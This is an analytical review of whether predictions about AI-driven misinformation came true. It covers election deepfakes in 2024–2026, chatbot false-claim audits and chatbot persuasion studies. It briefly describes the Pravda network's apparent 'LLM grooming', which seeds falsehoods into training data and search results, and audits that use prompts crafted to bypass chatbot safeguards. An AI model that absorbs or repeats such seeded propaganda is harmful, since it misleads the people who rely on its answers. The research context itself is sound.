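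### Counting the fakes

After the American vote, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use in the 2024 elections that Wired magazine had collected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they judged that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Campaigning was the most common harmless use. In 19 of the 22 campaign cases, the aim seemed to be better campaign material, such as a speech translated into another language. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI imitation of it to talk to voters. Journalists in Venezuela presented the news through AI avatars to avoid punishment by the government.

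Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor to make any of the 39 deceptive items without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

They also cited fact-checkers' counts of misinformation. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found cheap fakes about seven times as often as AI-generated content in the American election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. In one Indian cheap fake, someone had cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

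The finding that half of the cases were harmless depends partly on what Wired's reporters chose to collect. It also depends on how Kapoor and Narayanan classified the cases. For example, they counted chatbots' wrong answers about voting as non-deceptive because nobody had intended them to mislead. The cost estimates are more informative, but they are for single items. If a fake costs $300 to make by hand, ten thousand different ones cost $3 million, and people had always feared that AI would make the ten thousandth fake as cheap as the first. However, few people seem to have tried to make fakes on that scale, which is evidence against that fear.

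Other counts were also low. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, found 16 viral AI fakes in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It had previously found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since the start of 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Meta had an obvious interest in reporting a low number, but the independent counts were low too.

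### Why more fakes need not mean more deceived voters

Simon, Altay and Mercier had predicted this outcome a year earlier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), where they argued that each of the main fears about AI and misinformation was overblown.

People feared that AI would greatly increase the amount of false content. Simon, Altay and Mercier answered that a falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it, and that a larger supply raises consumption only if there is unmet demand. The internet already offers more misinformation than anyone could read, mostly free of charge, and the average user consumes very little of it. A small group of active partisans consumes most of it, because they distrust institutions and seek out stories that suit them. AI does not give these partisans more time to read misinformation or give other people a new reason to want it.

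Another fear was that the fakes would become more convincing. But Photoshop had been available for decades, and propagandists often did not bother with it, because a crude fake that suits the audience's opinions is good enough. Better fakes would also compete with much larger amounts of reliable news. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one, and AI makes every article 10% more persuasive, the reliable ones gain 50 times as much in total as the false one. Using estimates of this sort, Simon, Altay and Mercier calculated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall.

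The remaining fear was that AI would tailor a different lie to each voter. Sceptics replied that reaching voters had always been the expensive part, and that AI did not make it cheaper. They also said that experiments on political messages tailored to a person's traits had found small and inconsistent effects.

They acknowledged that nearly all of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive news media, and that they could not rule out worse effects elsewhere. They also thought misinformation was rare in those countries thanks to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals. So even the sceptics believed prevention had helped, though they credited institutions much older than AI policy.

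Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the question after the elections. They concluded that 2024 had confirmed their view, and that politicians' own willingness to lie had mattered far more than AI. They particularly stressed how hard it is to change anyone's vote. Kalla and Broockman, two political scientists, had combined 40 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising with nine of their own, and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Professionals with billions of dollars can barely move voters with real material, so an anonymous hoaxer will probably not do better with a fake.

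### Was 2024 a fair test?

Simon and his colleagues had argued that even a flood of AI fakes would do little harm. The results of 2024 fit that argument well, but they were a weaker test of it than its supporters suggest, because nobody found such a flood. The results mainly showed that few people had produced political deepfakes that attracted notice, and could not show what would have happened if many had.

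Some fakes may also have gone unrecognised. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised by how short Wired's list was and accepted that it might be missing many entries. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, listed 133 cases, though it had started collecting earlier. Both lists depended on someone noticing the fake, so the best fakes would be the most likely to be missed, especially those that people shared in private messages. But a fake has to reach a great many people to change an election, and some of them will usually complain.

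Effects are harder still to measure. Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin cast about 11.7 million votes for president in 2020. Every person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 22,000 switchers, or about 0.2% of those voters, could have wiped out a lead of 44,000. Suppose that a researcher wanted to find out whether a deepfake could have an effect that small. With voters evenly split, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard formula gives the number of people the researcher would need in each of two groups:

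n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.002² ≈ 980,000

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split vote, and 0.002 is the effect. The study would therefore need nearly 2 million people, and a post-election poll of a few thousand would be far too small to detect the effect. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that showed around 2 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. It found small differences in turnout, much smaller than commentators tend to assume, though evidently large enough to matter in a race as close as Hetzner's example.

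The American presidential election of 2024 was not that close. Trump led by a total of about 230,000 votes in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, the three states that would have given Kamala Harris the presidency. About 115,000 of his voters, in the right proportions across those states, would have had to switch to reverse the result. The claim that deepfakes would upend the 2024 elections was wrong. The more modest claim that a well-timed deepfake could tip a very close election is unresolved, and it may be impossible to tell even after one has done so.

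### Did safeguards prevent the harm?

People who gave the warnings can also say that the warnings worked. In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an agreement in Munich to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The FCC ruled that existing limits on robocalls applied to calls using AI-generated voices. Several American states passed laws on political deepfakes, and the makers of popular chatbots and image generators blocked many requests involving candidates.

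The companies' refusals are the closest thing to a record of harms prevented. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the American election, and Meta said that its image generator had refused 590,000. But a request for a picture of a candidate is not a plan to deceive anyone, and most of the people who made these requests may have wanted a joke. Anyone who did want to deceive could have used a less restrictive tool or ordinary editing software. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates also weaken the claim of mitigation, because if deceivers could have made the same items by hand for a few hundred dollars, blocking the AI tools would not have stopped a determined one.

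The law may have done more, since a $6 million fine is a good reason not to repeat the New Hampshire call. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that rules against such calls had existed for years and that the FCC enforced them whether or not the caller used AI. Any deterrent effect is therefore evidence for the value of ordinary telephone regulation.

A better example came in October 2026, when OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 made-up stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The adversary and its plan were real, and OpenAI cut off its access. But legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories, and the operation is weak evidence about deepfakes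 because it relied on written articles.

The 2026 elections came closer to showing what would happen without company blocks on deepfakes. There was still no federal law on AI in campaigns. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August and found that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. In follow-up tests in October, the centre found that major models created fake election images more readily than ever. Some protection remained, and *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) described AI companies setting up special teams for the vote. But if company blocks were the main reason decisive deepfakes were not widespread in 2024, such deepfakes should have been widespread in 2026.

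### Ads with a fake candidate

Most fakes in 2025 still looked like those of the year before. A few days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor posted and quickly deleted an AI-made video of criminals supporting his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, who also won.

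The following year, deepfakes became a normal part of American campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, added AI ads to its regular counts in May 2026 in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated the figures in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the project's October figures, and Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the final total.

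| 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | over $137 million |
| After the vote | no count given | $187 million |

Spending on AI ads had been about $50,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle. The final total was more than 3,000 times as high, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The multiple looks so large because the 2024 figure was tiny. In May, AI ads made up roughly 1% of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns had spent on races for Congress and governor. The figures also include any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI, whether or not it contained a deepfake. The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for suspicious images, so they certainly missed some.

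The best-known example was a video from the Republican party's Senate campaign committee. It shows a realistic deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, standing in front of a Texas flag and reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. He adds, "So true. So true." The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that Talarico never filmed any of it. The words "AI Generated" appear in a corner of the screen, in letters so small that many voters would miss them, according to The American Prospect (2026). The video is hard to classify as misinformation in the usual sense because Talarico did write the posts, although he did not read them out or make the added comments.

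Other ads looked more like cartoons. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing over playing cards marked "Death to America". Another showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) blamed the patchwork of state laws for the missing labels.

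The warnings of 2018 and 2024 were mostly about anonymous hoaxers and foreign governments. Some of these did appear, but the big spenders in 2026 were American political groups that bought ordinary advertising. OpenAI's staff had made a similar mistake about GPT-2 when they imagined a well-funded expert misusing it.

For years the press had expected deepfakes to disrupt elections, and in October 2026 some outlets said it was happening. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described defaced Bibles and a "Death to America" board game. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was "supposed to be" the first AI election and repeated the warning for the midterms. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote more cautiously that the effect of the ads was yet to be seen.

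The tone changed within days of the vote on 3 November. CNA published *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) on 12 November, and Javaid (2026) followed later that month with *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, had won in Texas, and the Republicans had suffered heavy losses at every level.

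The 2026 campaigns were a much harder test of Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument than those of 2024. They had said that the bottleneck was reaching people, but in 2026 campaigns paid $187 million to reach voters, and deepfakes were plentiful. The remaining obstacle was the difficulty of persuading anyone, which seems to have been enough to limit the deepfakes' effect.

But election results are a poor measure of an ad's effect. The president's party nearly always loses ground in midterm elections, and Republicans bought most of these ads. The ads could have won Republicans some votes in a bad year without changing the headlines after the vote. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

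The prediction that campaigns would make realistic deepfakes of their opponents saying things they never said has therefore come true, several years late. It should be rated "early" for 2018 to 2024 and "borne out" for 2026. The prediction that such deepfakes would decide elections has not come true in any case for which there is good evidence.

### Calling a real recording fake

Citron and her fellow law professor Robert Chesney had also warned that once people know convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a damaging but genuine recording as fake. They called this benefit the "liar's dividend". A count of deepfakes will not include it, because it does not require anyone to make one.

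WITNESS, Gregory's organisation, runs a service that examines suspected deepfakes for journalists and fact-checkers. About a third of its cases turned out to involve politicians calling real events fake. In a well-known example from August 2024, Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies, though thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

The figure shows that politicians often try this, but not how often it works. It covers only cases people sent to WITNESS, which are likely to be the disputed ones. Simon, Altay and Mercier thought the technology made little difference, because politicians had long denied genuine evidence. Trump had questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted of groping women, before most people had heard of deepfakes. The three researchers thought a denial succeeds when the audience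 already trusts the person making it.

Experiments partly support the warning that politicians could escape real scandals by calling them fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, three political scientists, showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real scandals, followed by the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video. Nobody yet knows whether video would still be as persuasive in a campaign full of deepfakes of the candidates.

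By 2026, experts pressed this version of the warning hardest. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported their fear that voters would doubt what was real as well as fall for what was fake. An expert told PolitiFact that candidates would have to spend time answering false stories instead of discussing their own plans. The experts CNA consulted after the vote thought the real damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust. According to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), election officials shared this worry because they regard public trust as their most valuable asset.

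These fears are reasonable, but they are harder to disprove than the original warning that a deepfake would swing an election, which would be a specific event with a date. Trust declines for many reasons, so a person who predicts that AI will erode it can point to almost any year in which it falls. The warnings themselves may also reduce trust, and psychologists have run experiments on whether hearing about deepfakes makes people doubt genuine videos. Politicians have used deepfakes as an excuse, as predicted, but it is still unclear whether deepfakes have damaged public trust in elections.

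### Who changed their minds

In 2018 Hwang bet that deepfakes would play no significant part in the 2020 election, but he sounded more worried as it approached. In 2020 he and Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, published an article headlined "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy". Newspapers usually write their own headlines, so he may not have chosen the wording. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later listed the headline among alarming ones that had not come true, and Hwang's 2018 forecast proved more accurate.

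Prominent experts who moved the other way after 2024 are harder to name. The researchers who explained why the predicted catastrophe had not happened were largely the people who had doubted it beforehand. Simon and Altay say so themselves, and Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2023 that a powerful text generator from Meta would not cause a wave of misinformation. Their record is good, but their agreement after the event does not show that experts changed their minds. The World Economic Forum again listed misinformation and the harmful effects of AI among its leading short-term risks in 2025.

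Simon and Altay see the repetition as part of a cycle in which each new technology sets off the panic again. The psychologist Amy Orben has called this cycle Sisyphean. Worry about faked pictures is older than AI. In 1912, when retouched photographs were the new danger, a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph of someone without their consent, but it died in the Senate. Two weeks after the 2026 midterms, Bode and Groome were already calling for preparations for 2028.

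## Fears that chatbots would spread misinformation, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Unlike GPT-2, which only continued a text, ChatGPT answered questions and followed instructions, and anyone with a web browser could use it. People soon warned that it would spread falsehoods. Some feared that propagandists would use chatbots to write their material. Others feared that chatbots would give false answers to people looking for accurate information, or would persuade people to believe false claims. Evidence for one of these fears is often irrelevant to the others, and much of the confusion in the press came from mixing them up.

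### Propaganda to order

In January 2023 analysts at NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false stories from their catalogue. It wrote 80 of them. *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023) includes some of the results, among them an article claiming that actors had played the victims of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

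The testers had asked ChatGPT for false stories, and many of their prompts told it to write in the voice of a known conspiracy theorist or in the style of a Russian state news agency. Some stories took as many as five tries, and ChatGPT refused to argue, as Donald Trump, that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. When it added warnings, they usually came after several paragraphs of falsehoods, where a propagandist could easily delete them.

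The test measured how readily ChatGPT would obey a dishonest user. Brewster and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to show what an ordinary user would encounter. But Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT found guilty of spreading misinformation* reported that ChatGPT had "classified 80 of the 100 false narratives as true", although nobody had asked it whether they were true. NewsGuard's own headline was not much more careful, because it used the word "superspreader" for a test that did not include an audience.

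In March 2023, Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster reported in *Despite OpenAI's Promises, the Company's New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently* that the newer GPT-4 had written up all 100 stories. When NewsGuard repeated the exercise in August, GPT-4 wrote up 98 and Google's chatbot Bard wrote up 80. So the safeguards of 2023 were weak against this kind of request, but the tests could not show how many propagandists were making such requests or whether anyone read the results.

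The companies that run chatbots can see some of this. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had shut down more than 40 networks that misused its AI since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and propagandists, and that they mostly used AI to speed up old methods. In June 2025 Ben Nimmo, who led its investigations, had said the influence operations it caught were generally not getting more engagement because of AI. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described an influence operation for hire that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped in October 2026 got further, because real news outlets published some of its stories.

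These reports cover only people the companies caught, so they miss propagandists who run freely downloadable models on their own computers. But outsiders can judge one very large operation without the companies' help. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a NewsGuard report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. NewsGuard has said that AI generated many of the articles, although it has also said that the network mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Hardly anyone seems to have visited the sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Simon, Altay and Mercier had predicted this, arguing that producing more falsehoods does not create more readers for them.

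As predicted, propagandists used chatbots, but the evidence so far suggests that this did not mislead the public on the unprecedented scale that was also predicted.

### How the prompts change the error rate

The fear that chatbots would give false answers to honest questions needs a different test. NewsGuard turned its exercise into a regular audit, at first monthly and later quarterly, and each audit covers ten false claims. Euronews (2025) explained that analysts test each chatbot on each claim with a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot gives only 30 answers per audit, so a single answer changes its score by more than three percentage points.

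The wording matters enormously. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* gives NewsGuard's results for Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. It failed on about 10% of neutral prompts, 60% of leading prompts and 80% of malicious ones. The average is 50%, which is the error rate NewsGuard reported for Le Chat in English. But that average assumes that a third of users are malicious. Suppose instead that 90% of the people who ask about such claims ask neutrally, 8% ask leading questions and 2% are malicious. The error rate would then be

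0.90 × 10% + 0.08 × 60% + 0.02 × 80% = 15.4%

The chatbot itself has not changed. The 90-8-2 split is invented, and only the chatbot companies could work out the real split. It is also reasonable to exclude the malicious prompts when judging this fear, because a person who asks for a false story and gets one has not been misled.

In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard replies that its prompts reflect how people behave. Some users want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe, and some activists then quote its answers as support. This is a fair defence of the leading prompts, since someone who has heard a rumour may well ask why something happened instead of whether it did. But it does little to justify averaging all three kinds of prompt into one headline figure.

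The best-known of those figures came from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), published that September. It found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explained that AI companies had given their chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to refuse.

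The error rate among actual answers rose by less than the doubling in the share of all prompts, from 26% to 35%, because the chatbots answered only 69% of prompts in 2024 (18 out of 69 is 26%). If all the other answers were correct debunkings, those rose too, from 51% of prompts to 65%. Whether the chatbots' overall effect got worse depends on how much harm a refusal does, and someone who gets no answer may find a worse one elsewhere.

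Error rates also varied widely between products. The Decoder reported rates of 10% for Claude and about 17% for Google's Gemini. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later.

### Did Russia contaminate the chatbots?

The Pravda network had so few readers that some researchers suspected it was not written for people. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The tactic involves publishing a false claim so many times that it gets into the text companies use to train their models, or into the search results that chatbots consult.

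The next month, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) was typical of the alarm that followed.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in Harvard's Misinformation Review, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to back up a falsehood.

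Alyukov and colleagues then looked at which questions had led the chatbots to cite Pravda. Three of the 13 questions were about broad Russian claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the citations, and the questions matching obscure stories produced 20. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had cited Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search finds mostly bad ones. They argued that if Russia had successfully contaminated the models, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

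They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using some designed to evade safety filters, and for counting cases where a chatbot repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard generally responds to failed replications by saying that it tests claims while they are spreading, and that chatbots improve once reliable debunkings are online. That could explain part of the gap, because NewsGuard's report had been online for a month by the time of the Harvard study. But some of the 15 stories dated from 2022, so they were no longer new when NewsGuard tested them. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) also found several chatbots repeating false claims even after it had published its fact checks.

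The Harvard study is small, as its authors say. Its 416 answers cover only 52 pairings of question and chatbot, each repeated eight times. The study is good evidence that NewsGuard's 33% figure does not apply to ordinary questions about Russian propaganda, but weaker evidence about what caused the errors.

The two explanations also overlap. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as something that states may attempt by targeting data voids, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that some failures were accidental and others the result of deliberate seeding. A propagandist who publishes the only articles on an obscure subject can influence what chatbots say about it without contaminating other sources. There is good evidence that the Pravda network put falsehoods where chatbots could find them, but little evidence that it changed what chatbots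 generally tell people about Russia or Ukraine.

### Ordinary questions about the news

The largest study of how chatbots answer ordinary news questions came in October 2025 from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them (EBU, 2025).

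The figure in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* included sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, although the headline made it sound like a rate of false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing as well as wrong attributions. Major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini also raised the total, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If the journalists assessed equal numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35%.

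Broadcasters are not neutral judges of chatbots, which compete with them for readers, and they have a particular interest in being credited. Still, major inaccuracies in one out of five answers are a serious failing, and the journalists found them without using malicious prompts.

By early 2026 chatbots were considerably better at simple factual questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), using each day's BBC reporting in six languages over two weeks in February. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and three others exceeded 90%. When the chatbots had no list of options to choose from, their accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average. They got 79% right in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. They could read Hindi well but often failed to find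 the Hindi article and answered from an English source with different details. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found an English page that put the figure at 10 to 12% and answered 10%.

The researchers also slipped a small error into some of the English questions, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Four leading chatbots had scored 88 to 96% on correctly worded questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 70% on the altered questions and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of the errors but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

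This is more worrying than NewsGuard's leading prompts, because even careful, unbiased people often misremember names and dates.

NewsGuard's own rate has fallen since the summer of 2025, to just over 28% in January 2026, according to *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR ran a test with no malicious prompts. In July they asked six chatbots about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, once neutrally and once with a leading question. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot corrected the error. Overall, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims.

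NPR also checked what a person would have found through an ordinary web search, which the earlier audits had not done. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries that now appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures included useful context. NPR also found one Meta AI answer that presented a false story as fact and raised a doubt about it only in the sixth paragraph.

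The audits disagree mainly because they asked different questions and counted different things as failures:

| Audit | Prompts | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Russian claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten false claims, each put neutrally, leadingly and maliciously | Repeating the claim | 35% |
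| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | Questions about the news | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | Questions about the news | Major inaccuracy | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Multiple-choice questions on that day's news | Wrong answer | 4 to 31% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Similar questions with a small error added | Wrong answer | 30 to 81% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, each put neutrally and leadingly | No clear debunking | About 25% |

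Chatbots gave people false answers from the start, as people had feared, and still did in 2026, when they were much better informed. Judging by the headlines, the press focused mostly on Russian plots and single alarming percentages. It underplayed duller problems that affect far more people, such as missing sources, weak coverage of languages like Hindi, and honest questions with a small mistake in them.

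### Who asks, and who believes the answers

The harm from these errors depends on how many people rely on the answers. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, found that 10% of people used chatbots for news every week, up from 7% in 2025, and that only 1% called AI their main source. Press Gazette reported that use for news was still at 4% in Britain and 6% in the United States. Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reported a much higher figure from the regulator Ofcom, which used a different measure.

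People use chatbots far more for other things than for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of AI tools for any purpose had risen from 18% to 34% in a year across six countries, and that looking up information had become the main reason people used them. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, 35% get the latest news and 34% ask for summaries. A third ask whether a news source is reliable, although chatbots often have trouble with sources themselves.

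In the 2026 survey, only 20% of people trusted what chatbots told them about the news, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbots on news was 44% among people who used them and 17% among those who did not. A single survey can't show whether users came to trust chatbots because they found them reliable or started using them because they already trusted them.

Americans were sceptical too. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, and only 26% agreed that generative AI could tell true from false. Years of alarming headlines may have made people wary, but about 53% of respondents had themselves seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

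This wariness offers some protection, since people who doubt an answer may check it. Chatbot users who click through to the original story are more likely than search or social media users to say they did so to verify it. But the Reuters figures on chatbots exclude the AI summaries above search results. These summaries did worse in NPR's test, and Google users see them without choosing to consult an AI and cannot turn them off.

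### Can a chatbot talk people round?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that one of his greatest concerns was "one-on-one interactive disinformation". He meant that a chatbot might argue with a person, answer each objection and change their mind. At the time there was little direct evidence that chatbots could do this, and sceptics had good reason to doubt it, because campaign advertising rarely changes anyone's vote.

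Two large sets of experiments appeared in December 2025. In one, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who had each talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. The researchers compared how far these people agreed with a political statement with how far people agreed when no chatbot had tried to persuade them. The models changed people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect, so the sceptics seem to have been right to doubt the power of personalised lies.

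The most effective strategy was to give the person a lot of information. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate, which Suzgun and colleagues cite as a reason to worry about chatbots as a source of news. One plausible explanation is that a model told to produce as many facts as possible for one side runs out of accurate ones. Anyone who builds a chatbot to win arguments is therefore likely to get one that also misinforms people, even if they don't intend to. The finding does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

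In the other experiments, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk before the 2024 election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles in 2025. Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate. The chatbots mostly argued with facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

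A shift of 3.9 points on a scale does not mean that 3.9% of voters would switch sides. The participants had also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot as part of a study. A campaign would have to find voters willing to do the same, and those voters may already agree with it. It would face the same difficulty in reaching people that did so much to limit deepfakes and the Pravda network.

It may not apply for as long, though, because people now go to chatbots by choice. A company that trained its chatbot to favour a party or a product would not need to find an audience. Altman voiced his fear more than two years before these experiments showed that chatbots could shift political opinions in conversation while getting facts wrong. It is not known whether anyone has used a chatbot to do this to the public on a large scale, and it would be hard for outsiders to detect because the conversations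 are private.

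## Warnings of extinction and biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, scientists and executives signed public warnings that AI might escape human control or kill everyone, but they did not say when. That July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate hearing that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026, so people can now compare his warning with what happened. Critics fault the extinction warnings because nobody can check them this way.

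### Two warnings without a date

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. They asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the labs refused. No major lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

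The letter consisted mostly of requests and questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The signatories proposed a six-month pause but never said that a disaster would happen in that time, so the absence of one is not evidence against them.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Bengio and Russell signed again. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers.

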